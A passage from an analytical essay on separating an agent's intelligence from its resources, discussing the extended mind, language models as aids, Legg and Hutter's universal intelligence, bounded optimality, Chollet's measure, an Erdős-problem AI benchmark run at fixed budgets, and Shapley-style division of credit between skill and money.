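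A password is a clearer case, because it has almost no use except to open something. The village idiot may memorise his bank password, while another man with the same luck keeps his on a card in his wallet. By the parity principle the two cases are alike, provided that the second man always has the wallet with him. They differ in safekeeping, since a card is easier to lose or steal and a memorised password is easier to forget. A trusting buyer would pay almost the full balance of the account for sole use of either password, and nothing once the bank had cancelled it. The money is therefore wealth in both cases, even if the password is part of a man's memory.

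### A hired expert, and the money to hire one

Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why a mind could not extend into other people. They suggest that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple might serve as the other's notebook, and that a secretary, an accountant or a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals might also hold a person's beliefs. A shop owner might have used the same accountant for 20 years, be able to reach him within minutes and never question his figures. She would then rely on him about as constantly and trustingly as Otto relies on his notebook.

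But the accountant has goals of his own. Suppose one investment would earn her £5,000 and another £3,000, and he receives a £1,000 commission only if she buys the second. He has a reason to recommend the worse investment, which a notebook never has. He can also resign, raise his fees or go to work for a competitor. When Clark later restated the trust condition, in a passage Adams and Aizawa quote, he contrasted the extended mind's resources with other people's opinions, which we usually examine critically.

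Zed Adams and Maher give another reason for keeping the accountant outside the client's mind in *Cognitive Spread*. (Fred Adams, who wrote with Aizawa, is a different person.) They deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, but they hold that thinking spreads across several parts only when the system as a whole takes responsibility for its meaningful activity. A client and her accountant rarely form such a system, since she asks him to explain his mistake if the tax return is wrong.

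The accountant's expertise is therefore external to the shop owner, however much she trusts him. Her own intelligence shows in whom she hires, what she asks and whether she notices bad advice. If the agent is a firm that employs both of them, his expertise is internal to the firm, although the firm loses it if he leaves.

Money that could hire an accountant is even less a part of a person's intelligence than the accountant is. If being able to pay for an answer meant knowing it, a billionaire would know most of medicine, just as Otto would know every listed telephone number if being able to look it up were enough. Money also doesn't help with any particular problem until its owner spends it, and, like Louis XV, she may not know whose advice to buy. Anyone else could use the same money, and a court could seize it, so it is wealth even if she spends all of it on experts.

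### Rented computers

A rented computer has none of the accountant's private goals, and it works much faster. Clark and Chalmers imagine future modules that people could plug into their brains for extra short-term memory. They say that processes involving such a module would be as much a part of thinking as if the module had always been there. A rented computer with a fast enough connection might provide the same memory, so on their view paying for an hour's rental could extend a person's thinking for that hour.

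A rented computer would still be wealth even if it played a part in the customer's thinking. The provider sells the same machine time to anyone who pays, and when the rental ends, the next customer can do whatever the last one could. Something can be part of a person's thinking and still be transferable, so the parity principle alone is not enough to determine whether it is wealth. A measure of the customer's ability should exclude the rented machine but include her skill in programming it.

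The answer is less obvious for a computer program, which can't do anything without hardware. Suppose a chess program runs adequately on one processor, and its owner rents 99 more so that it can examine more moves. The program needs the first processor to play at all, as a person needs a brain. The other 99 are resources, because the owner could return them and the program would still play, though less well. But the program might also run very slowly on a tenth of a processor, so where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. Comparisons therefore need a convention, such as treating hardware as internal only if every program in the comparison receives it.

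### A language model used all day

A language model is always available, like the notebook, gives advice, like the accountant, and is sold by subscription, like the rented computer. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that when a user repeatedly relies on a system to develop ideas, the system may, under some conditions, be taking part in her thinking rather than replacing it. Noller similarly treats language models as part of extended human agency.

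The difficulty is that the original conditions for an extended mind include automatic trust. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto doesn't check his notebook, but users should check what a language model tells them. By the original conditions, a person who uses the model well is consulting it, not extending her mind. The paper prefers Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 2019 concept of "AI extenders", which does not require automatic trust. Requiring it has the strange result that a gullible user would have a more extended mind than a careful one. It also seems too strict even for what is in the head, since people check their own memories, for example by going back to see whether they locked the door.

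*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (Barak, 2023) compares language models to forklifts. Olga Liashchuk can carry a 300-kilogram yoke for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker, but he could lift more with a forklift. He argues that if strength is whatever someone can lift by any means, it makes sense to treat it as a property of a system, and that the same may be true of intelligence. But many drivers can use the same forklift. If two analysts have the same model, the model can't explain why one does better work, although skill in using it might.

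Barak also observes that a prompt or further training can make a language model act as an agent. A model that pursued its own goals would be more like the accountant. A model without its own goals may still serve its provider's. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* makes this point about phones, which extend people's minds into products that companies own, monitor and partly manipulate. A provider can also change or withdraw the model without asking the user. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a further condition for counting AI as part of a mind. A subscriber usually has much less control over the model than Otto has over his notebook, whose entries he can correct or copy into a new book.

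For one person, then, the model is external and her skill in questioning and checking it is internal. Her own written notes, which the model searches before answering, are closer to Otto's notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that Smart, Clowes and Clark see a structural similarity between the extended mind and models that look up stored information in this way.

It may be hard to tell a writer's contribution from the model's. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, use the word "midtended" for work that lies between what a person steers from within and what happens in an extended process. A writer who accepts the model's next paragraph may make an argument she had not planned. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* suggests asking both how a student and an AI system share a task and whether the system is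 part of the student's mind. An examiner can find out who set the goal and who caught the errors without settling the second question. The roles may even reverse. A user who only fetches information for a plan the model made has become one of the model's resources. Clark holds that extended thinking stays centred on the organism, but *Extended Cognition and the Internet* disputes this and considers machines that extend their own processing through people.

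Long use can also change the user's own abilities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists skill atrophy among the risks of AI extenders, along with dependency and manipulation. Suppose an analyst could write six reports a week before she had a language model and ten with it, but after two years can write only four alone. If she lost the model now, she would write six fewer reports a week, although it originally added only four. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that cutting someone off from a system she reasons with needs justification even if the system is mere scaffolding. That may well be right, but the size of her loss doesn't show that the model has become part of her, since two of those six reports are work she used to be able to do herself. Otto, by contrast, would lose more than a thief would gain because of what he wrote in the notebook.

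## Comparing intelligence at equal resources

Once an observer has decided what counts as an agent's resources, the obvious way to compare two agents is to give them the same resources and see which does better. It is easy to give both the same chess pieces, but much harder to give them the same schooling, computing power or experience. Researchers have tried several ways to exclude resources from a measure of intelligence, but none excludes them completely.

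### Taking away the aids

IQ testers use the simplest method. They forbid calculators, notes and telephones, set a time limit and give everybody the same kind of questions. A rich candidate can't hire a mathematician during the test, so the money she has that day makes no difference. But she still benefits from what her money bought earlier, such as two years with a tutor who taught her to solve number puzzles. That may not matter to an employer who wants to know what she can do now, but nobody can tell from her score how she would have done with a poorer child's schooling.

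Machines raise a further difficulty because, as Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence*, IQ testers assume that a candidate is more than a collection of special methods for answering common test questions. That is a safe assumption about a person or even an ape. A computer, however, might contain separate routines for number series, shapes and verbal analogies, each using a method its programmers worked out in advance. It could get a respectable score and be almost useless at anything else.

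It is also unclear whether a computer's processor counts as an aid. Entrants in computer Go contests have supplied their own hardware, so a win could come from a better program or a more powerful computer.

### Dividing by resources

Another method is to let agents use different amounts of resources and correct for the difference afterwards. In October 2008 Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization". *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarizes this as dividing an agent's optimization power by the resources it needed, or by the amount of optimization that had already gone into making the agent. "Cross-domain" means that the agent has to succeed at many kinds of problem.

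Yudkowsky had a good reason for wanting to count resources. Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, but it took billions of years. In his follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would make far better products than biology has. A measure that left out resources might rank natural selection above human engineers.

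The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by the resources used "makes little sense", and recommended studying how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky accepted much of this. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimization with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed.

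The arithmetic of bits supports him. Blind guessing would match a 40-bit outcome about once in 1.1 trillion tries. If each guess took one operation, a blind guesser with a trillion operations would do about as well as the first mind. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, so with two trillion operations it could expect about 41 bits. Reaching 80 bits would take about a trillion times as many guesses as reaching 40. The second mind therefore did far better than blind guessing, but the ratio doesn't show this.

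The ratio also favours agents that do very little computation. A single blind guess among a very large number of outcomes scores about 1.4 bits on average. Even if that guess took a thousand operations, it would yield about 36 million times as many bits per operation as either mind.

A commenter on the post raised another problem. An agent pursuing all its final goals has no reason to economise, because it has no other goal to save resources for. A program whose only goal is to win tonight's chess match loses nothing by using its processor until the last second. If it uses a trillion operations where a billion would have been enough, that may only mean it had no other use for them.

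Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by "total resources" was "handwaving", a way of telling people to consider resources. He wrote that he might have to be content with a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. Some pairs of agents would then have no ranking. For example, if one program plans delivery routes by good rules of thumb and another by systematic search, the first may find better routes when both have little computing time, and the second when both have a lot.

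| Computing time | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 seconds | 12 bits | 7 bits |
| 100 seconds | 15 bits | 14 bits |
| 1,000 seconds | 18 bits | 21 bits |

A is better on budgets under about three minutes, and B is better on longer ones. Averaging doesn't settle which is more intelligent, because the result depends on which budgets are included. Over all four budgets A averages 13.5 bits and B 10.5, but over the two largest A averages 16.5 and B 17.5. A is the better choice for a courier who has to replan at every traffic light, while B is better for a firm that plans its routes overnight. Another commenter suggested treating the ability to use extra resources as a separate dimension of intelligence, since a human mind with ten times the memory might work better or might be overwhelmed. B is ahead on that dimension, but A is still better when time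 is short.

### Averaging over environments

Legg and Hutter avoid dividing by anything. They test an agent in every environment they can define and take a weighted total of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in *E*

The "universal intelligence" Υ(π) of an agent with policy π is a single number. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. An intelligent player would notice the pattern if the coins were biased and change its guess.

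*E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the complexity of an environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. This length depends partly on the programming language. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. For example, an environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other gets a combined score of 0.05, while a specialist that earns the maximum of 1 only in the more complex environment gets about 0.001.

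This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess. They rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because the simple program can learn something in many environments. They write that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The formula defines intelligence but doesn't provide a practical test, since no program can calculate *K* for every environment. A tester could only estimate the score from a sample of environments.

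The formula can answer Aird's billion-dollar objection in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*. A world where an agent starts with a billion dollars and a world where it starts with nothing are two different environments, and the score includes both. Suppose Ann can expect a reward of 0.3 in the poor world and 0.6 in the rich one, while Bob can expect 0.2 and 0.5. If Bob inherits the billion and Ann doesn't, he can expect a reward of 0.5 and she can expect only 0.3. But Ann's score across the two worlds is higher because she does better than Bob in each, and the inheritance changes neither score.

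The commenter who defended the formula against Aird described power as the ability to achieve goals in one fixed environment, and Legg and Hutter's intelligence as the ability to get high reward in many. The commenter added that an algorithm could be charismatic if it had social skills or could learn them easily, but that it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically strong, because strength would have to be a fact about the environment. Aird accepted that the definition works with these assumptions, but objected that people often state such definitions without them. For example, they define intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", but a billionaire can solve many hard problems by paying someone else.

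The defence depends on a clear boundary between the agent and the environment. In the formula, the two only exchange signals, and nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy. The commenter called this picture "dualistic" and admitted that the boundary becomes fuzzier when the agent is part of the world it acts on. People are part of the world in this way, since a blow to the head or a bad night's sleep changes how they choose. The same is true of a program that spends its billion dollars on more memory for itself, but the formula can't represent the purchase as a change in the agent.

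Legg and Hutter also put no limit on an agent's computing power. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent can think for a second or a century before each action without penalty. They regard adding resource limits to the definition as "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent already has them, and that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

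The rat example is a good argument against dividing by brain size, since people judge intelligence by what a mind can do. But accepting it only partly separates an agent's abilities from its resources. A billion dollars in the agent's bank account has no effect on its score, but the same amount spent on processors inside the agent may raise it a great deal. Legg and Hutter call efficiency a key goal of AI research, though they keep it separate from intelligence.

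### Separating the program from the machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, bring the machine back in. They divide an agent into an architecture *M*, which is the hardware that runs it, and a program *l*. An agent is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it will face:

*l*\* = the program *l* that makes *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) as large as possible, out of all programs that can run on *M*

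*E* is now whatever set of environments the designer has in mind. Russell and Subramanian wanted a standard that a real system could meet. A program that searched every line of play to the end of the game would choose the right chess move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose by running out of time. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, although Russell and Subramanian don't identify it.

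They illustrate the standard with an automated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. In a numerical example, one decision procedure takes 2 seconds and produces decisions of quality 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for a quality of 0.5, and a third takes 7 seconds for 0.7. Quality divided by time is 0.1 per second for all three, so the choice depends on the deadline. A machine that has 3 seconds per letter must use the fastest procedure, but one that has 8 seconds should use the slowest. On a machine twice as fast, the third procedure takes only 3.5 seconds, so it can meet a 4-second deadline that it would have missed before.

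If the deadline is uncertain, Russell and Subramanian compare the quality of the decision each program would have ready at each moment. A program whose decision is at least as good at every moment is at least as good overall, however likely each deadline is. If each program is better at some moments, as with the two route planners, the ranking depends on how likely short and long deadlines are. This makes Yudkowsky's partial ordering precise when time is the only resource that varies. Specifying the probability of each deadline turns it into a full ordering.

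Bounded optimality is more useful for designing programs than for ranking minds. A perfect program for a pocket calculator meets the standard and a mediocre program for a supercomputer doesn't, even though the supercomputer may solve far harder problems. Running both programs on the same machine would be fairer, but programmers write for particular hardware, so the choice of machine may decide which program does better. People can't be compared this way, because nobody can run one person's thinking on another person's brain. Even when programs share a machine, the comparison ignores how much knowledge their designers built in. The best chess program for eight megabytes may owe much of its success to stored opening moves that human players worked out over centuries.

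### Controlling for knowledge and experience

François Chollet, an AI researcher, focused on prior knowledge in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can increase it by building in knowledge of the task or by training a system on enormous amounts of data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how much the new tasks differ from that experience. To compare people with programs, he designed visual puzzles that require only very basic knowledge, such as the idea that the world contains countable objects. Each puzzle comes with only a few worked examples, so memorising thousands of similar cases should be little help.

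Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, one after 100 practice games and the other after 100,000. By Chollet's standard, the first is much more intelligent, provided its designers didn't build in a strategy for a similar game.

Legg and Hutter had made the related point that dealing with a hard problem at once is a matter of experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of solutions might work. One of their examples shows how the time allowed for learning can affect a comparison. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has 90 points and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the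 time allowed for learning depends on the environments, because each has a fixed total reward that can come early or late.

Chollet's controls remove much of what schooling adds to an IQ score, but they are hard to apply. A tester can count practice games, but has no comparable way to measure what a person knows from evolution and childhood, or what a language model has learned from a large part of the internet. Chollet's definition also doesn't account for computing power, so a program that learns from few examples by running for a month has an advantage over one that learns from the same examples in a minute.

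### Equal energy and equal money

More recent work tries to express all of an agent's resources in a single unit, which in *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) is energy. The paper treats a system as an algorithm together with its hardware, and measures the system's intelligence as a weighted total of its scores on a fixed list of tasks. Dividing the power the system consumes by that total gives its watts per unit of intelligence, where lower is better.

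Physics sets a minimum for this figure if Perrier's assumptions hold. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Perrier assumes that a system's intelligence can't exceed a fixed multiple of the number of such irreversible operations it performs. Efficiency can then improve either through hardware that wastes less energy or through an algorithm that gets more intelligence from each operation. This comes close to separating the program from the machine, but it depends on that assumption, and Perrier says it is unclear how generally the assumption holds.

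In practice, people can measure only the combined figure. Perrier gives the example of running the same neural network on an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a chip modelled on neurons. The ordinary processor uses the most watts per unit of intelligence and the neuron-like chip uses the fewest. The ratio also has the same defect as Yudkowsky's. A pocket calculator that scored 0.01 on the list of tasks and used a thousandth of a watt would need 0.1 watts per unit, while a person who scored 0.8 with a 20-watt brain would need 25.

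A tester can also avoid the ratio by fixing the budget in advance and comparing results directly. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, describes such a test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered important and difficult from the many hundreds posed by fellow mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were still unsolved in August 2026. An AI model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Every model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

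*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) also gives all the models the same software for algebra and programming and the same offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, without internet access or human help. Epoch AI tested five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

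This is good evidence that Astra was better than the other four at this task on this budget. The test doesn't rank the other four, since they all scored zero. It also measures more than the ability to find a proof, because writing an argument in Lean can take far more work than discovering it. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long.

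Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems for over $220,000 of computing, compared with 2 for roughly $20,000 in the official run. The costs of single solutions are a better guide to what extra money buys than these totals, because much of the spending went on repeating problems Astra had already solved and on trying others up to five times without success. The three additional problems each took more than $300, with the cheapest solutions costing $363, $405 and $617. A somewhat larger allowance could therefore have raised the official score without any change in the model.

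The official run accidentally tested two meanings of "equal resources". OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra actually cost about twice as much, and attempts that reached the $300 limit had cost between $545 and $572. Astra solved three problems under that limit. Adamczewski and Bloom then removed the one that had cost $405 at the true prices, which left two. So Astra scored three when it could process about as much text as $300 would buy from Sol, and two when it could spend as much money. The correction is imperfect because Astra saw the wrong figure for its remaining budget and may have paced its work differently. Astra comes first either way, but if the scores were closer, the choice between equal text and equal money could decide which model wins.

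With a dollar limit, scores can also depend on what companies charge. If OpenAI halved its prices, the same model could do twice as much work for $300 and might score higher. The $300 pays only for running the model, so a company that spent ten times as much on training as its rivals gets the same limit as they do.

The benchmark controlled for prior knowledge at first, because its problems were unsolved and no model could have read a solution. But the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Future models may have those proofs in their training data. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out any problem solved before any of the models' training data ends and compare all the models on the rest.

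### Different bundles

Epoch AI could equalise budgets, hours and software because it set up the test itself. In business or war, nobody assigns the resources, and rivals often have different kinds, as when one firm has cash and another has loyal customers. To judge whether they compete on equal terms, an observer has to know every resource that helps them and how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

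Market prices are the usual way to compare different resources, and Yudkowsky considers them in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He replies that this leaves the valuation to the traders who set the prices, and foolish traders set foolish prices. Some resources also have no useful price. A writer may draw on a thousand memories for one essay, but neither the memories nor the sentences are interchangeable, so it is hard to say how much she has used.

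An agent's own choices are no better a guide. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that would rather have two more units of processing than one more unit of memory, and asks how an observer could interpret this. A unit of memory might be worth about twice as much as a unit of processing to any mind, or this mind might be bad at using processors. The observer can't tell which without already knowing how well the mind uses each resource, and that is part of what the observer wanted to learn by measuring its intelligence.

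A tester can avoid comparing the value of two agents' resource bundles by exchanging them. If one program has a fast processor and little memory, and another has a slow processor and plenty of memory, the tester can run both programs on both machines. If one program does better than the other on each machine, it ranks higher on those two bundles, regardless of the machines' relative value. If each program does better than the other on its own machine, the test doesn't rank them. The method also works only for resources that can be transferred. People can't exchange childhoods or educations, so the better-taught of two people will still look more intelligent than she would have with the other's schooling.

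## Dividing the credit between intelligence and resources

When nobody can equalise or swap two agents' resources, people still want to know how much of a success was due to ability and how much to money or equipment. Economists often have to relate a result to its inputs, and Robin Hanson recommended one of their methods when he objected to dividing optimization power by resources.

### The production function

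A production function is a rule that gives the output to expect from each combination of inputs. For a small shop, the output might be monthly profit and the inputs the owner's skill, her hours of work and her stock:

profit = *f*(skill, hours, stock)

Hanson, whose comments Yudkowsky quotes in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, wanted to study this function's partial derivatives. The partial derivative for stock is the extra profit from each extra pound's worth of stock when skill and hours stay the same. Each input has its own derivative, so an observer doesn't have to add skill, hours and stock together, as she would to divide by "total resources". Hanson thought the hard part was grouping many tasks and inputs into a few and deciding which inputs count as intelligence.

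Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative is also a division of extra output by extra resource, and asked whether it was really much less naive. The derivative is less naive in at least one way. A shop that makes £500 a month from £10,000 of stock earns 5 percent a month on average, but if its shelves are full, another £1,000 of stock may add nothing. An owner deciding whether to buy more needs to know what the extra stock would earn.

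He next objected that production functions suit goods like coal or computing time, where one unit is as good as another, but not ideas. Two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one, so every useful idea is unique, and ideas have no natural unit or reliable price. This makes a research laboratory's output hard to measure, but it doesn't defeat Hanson's proposal. Hanson said his point would hold even if output were measured in Yudkowsky's own bits, and the chance of reaching a stated goal would also work as a measure.

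Yudkowsky's strongest reply was that a clever agent may find a method that the function leaves out. He wanted a definition of intelligence that gives credit for creative shortcuts, since in real life nothing stops a chess player from lifting the opponent's queen off the board. An intelligent agent may skip the intermediate tasks that economists measure, and an economy might even replace money with something else. An economist in 1774, for example, could have compared what families spent on physicians with how many of them survived smallpox. That function would have had no term for cowpox, which Benjamin Jesty used to protect his family at almost no cost. A production function fitted to past results is therefore most reliable for agents that work in familiar ways.

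### Two merchants

An invented example shows what a production function can and can't do. Suppose a merchant may be skilled or unskilled and may start with a small purse or a large one. His chance of bringing a cargo home at a profit is:

| | Small purse | Large purse |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Skilled | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Skill adds 0.20 to the chance of success if the purse is small (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.50 if it is large (0.90 − 0.40). The larger purse adds 0.30 for an unskilled merchant and 0.60 for a skilled one. Each input is worth more when the merchant has the other, so skill and money are complements. The interaction is the amount by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains:

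0.80 − (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.30

The pattern is the same as in the earlier example of random and perfect choosers, where skill made no difference until there was more than one option.

A skilled merchant with a large purse has a chance 0.80 higher than an unskilled merchant with a small one. To divide this gain, we can add the inputs one at a time, but the answer depends on the order. If we add skill first, skill gets 0.20 and money gets 0.60. If we add money first, money gets 0.30 and skill gets 0.50. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 that the members of a coalition should each receive the average of what they add over all possible orders. Here the averages are:

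skill: (0.20 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.35

money: (0.60 + 0.30) ÷ 2 = 0.45

The two shares add up to 0.80. Each share is what the input adds alone plus half of the interaction. The remaining 0.10 is the chance that an unskilled merchant with a small purse already had, so it is not credited to either input.

The shares would also add up if we divided the 0.80 in proportion to what each input adds alone, which is 0.20 for skill and 0.30 for money. Skill would then get 0.32 and money 0.48. Shapley proved that his averaging rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, such as giving nothing to an input that never makes a difference and equal shares to inputs that always make the same difference. Someone who finds those conditions fair has a reason to use the rule, but the conditions are standards of fairness rather than facts about trade.

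### When causes interact

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that when causes interact, we can't say how much of a single result each one produced. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If each man lays bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But if only one man lays bricks while his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Lewontin wrote that it also makes no sense to say that so many inches of a man's height come from his genes and so many from his environment. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) describes this view of single cases as widely accepted.

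By this argument, the facts are the four chances in the table. If a skilled merchant with a large purse makes a profitable voyage, no fact about the voyage makes it 44 percent due to skill, even though skill's share, 0.35, is about 44 percent of 0.80. If the chance for a skilled merchant with a large purse were 0.60 instead of 0.90, skill and money would not interact. Skill would add 0.20 and money 0.30 in either order, so the credit could be divided by simply counting what each added.

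Statisticians often try to avoid the problem by dividing up the differences within a population instead of a single result. The usual method, analysis of variance, calculates how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on who is in the population. The merchants illustrate this. Imagine a town where half the merchants are skilled, half have large purses, and skill and money are unrelated. Money accounts for 58 percent of the variance in their chances of success, skill for 35 percent, and the interaction for the rest. In another town, half the merchants are skilled but nine in ten have large purses. There skill accounts for 73 percent and money for 24 percent. Skill and money affect a merchant's chances in the same way in both towns, but money accounts for less of the variance in the second because most merchants there have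 large purses.

We also can't tell from the variance due to a cause what would happen if everybody had the same amount of it. In a third town, half the merchants are skilled and nine in ten have small purses. The variance in their chances is about 0.033. If everyone had a large purse, money could no longer explain any differences, but the variance would rise to 0.0625, because skill matters more to merchants with large purses. Lewontin described the same effect in genetics, where holding the environment constant may increase the variation among organisms.

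He preferred to study the norm of reaction, a full record of how each genotype turns out in each environment. His example used data on fruit flies that the geneticists Dobzhansky and Spassky published in 1944. When he plotted the survival of larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, many of the lines crossed, so no single ranking held at every temperature. The table of merchants is a norm of reaction for trade. It shows directly that a skilled merchant with a small purse should look for an investor, and that an unskilled merchant with a large purse would gain more from training (0.50) than one with a small purse (0.20).

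The Shapley figure can't replace the table for such decisions, because a larger purse always adds either 0.30 or 0.60, never 0.45. The figure is more useful to two partners, one with skill and the other with money, who want a rule for sharing what they gain by working together. If success pays £1,000, their expected gain over an unskilled merchant with a small purse is £800, and the rule gives £350 to the skilled partner and £450 to the investor. An actual bargain may be different. If investors are plentiful and skilled merchants are scarce, competition may push the investor's share down towards £300, the amount his money would add with an unskilled partner.

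The shares also depend on how we list the inputs. Suppose the large purse pays for a ship and a cargo, each useless without the other. If we count them as two inputs, there are six possible orders instead of two. Skill then gets 0.30, and the ship and the cargo get 0.25 each. Skill's share falls by 0.05 because we split the purse into two inputs, even though the four chances haven't changed.

We also need to define "skilled" before we can fill in the table. Taylor (2006), in *“The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes” Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for failing to keep effects separate from measurable factors. We could easily make the same mistake by calling merchants skilled because they succeed. The table would then show that skill leads to success, whether or not it does. To avoid this, we need a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as years of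 training or a test.

### Resources that intelligence earned

The purse is a given in the table, but many merchants earn their purses. Suppose every merchant starts with a small purse and gets a large one, which he keeps, after his first success. A skilled merchant's chance of success rises from 0.30 on the first voyage to 0.48 on the second and about 0.61 on the third. An unskilled merchant's chance rises only from 0.10 to 0.13 and then to about 0.16. An observer who begins with the third voyage will credit part of the skilled merchant's advantage to his money, while one who begins with the first will credit all of it to skill.

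Both observers can be right, because they are comparing him with different people. We need to know only how much money he has now to predict the next voyage, but we would like to know how he got it to judge his ability, since a skilled heir with the same amount of money has the same prospects.

Even a purse that somebody earned is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. If skill triples a merchant's chance of earning a large purse on a first voyage, from 10% to 30%, then among 100 skilled and 900 unskilled merchants, about 30 of the skilled and 90 of the unskilled will succeed. Three quarters of the merchants who have just earned a large purse are therefore unskilled.

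Money can also buy ability, as when a merchant pays for lessons. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers an AI that becomes more intelligent by using its intelligence to obtain more computing power or better algorithms. He notes that people have long reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He says that how much an AI would gain this way is an open problem.

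He describes the possible answers with a number *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If each unit of improvement leads to half a unit more (*k* = 0.5), an initial gain of one unit levels off at two units in total. The agent's original endowment would still explain much of what it could do. If *k* is 1.1, the gain in the twentieth round of reinvestment is nearly seven times the original one, and most of the agent's later ability comes from things it acquired. Any division of credit between such an agent's intelligence and its resources has to specify a date, because processors it bought last year may be part of its mind this year.

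### Exchange rates

Another way to compare ability with resources is to ask how much extra money or computation a weaker agent would need to match a stronger one. This avoids dividing credit for a joint result, and it suits practical decisions such as whether to hire a better manager or borrow more capital.

Suppose the small purse holds £1,000 and the large one £10,000, and each extra pound raises an unskilled merchant's chance by the same amount. He needs £7,000 to match a skilled merchant who has £1,000, so skill is worth £6,000 to someone with a small purse. He needs £25,000 to match a skilled merchant who has £10,000, so skill is worth £15,000 to someone with a large one. The exchange rate between skill and money depends on the starting point because the two are complements.

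The second figure also assumes that extra money keeps helping at the same rate. If an unskilled merchant's chance levels off at 0.60, no amount of money will raise it to 0.90. Similarly, Louis XV could not buy a cure for smallpox.

Computation often has diminishing returns too. Yudkowsky presents the argument that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in performance, as part of a case he doesn't fully endorse. Suppose a program, like the blind guesser earlier, gains only one bit of optimization each time its computing power doubles. If it is 10 bits behind a better program, it needs about a thousand times as much computing power to catch up. A modest improvement in design can therefore make up for having much less hardware.

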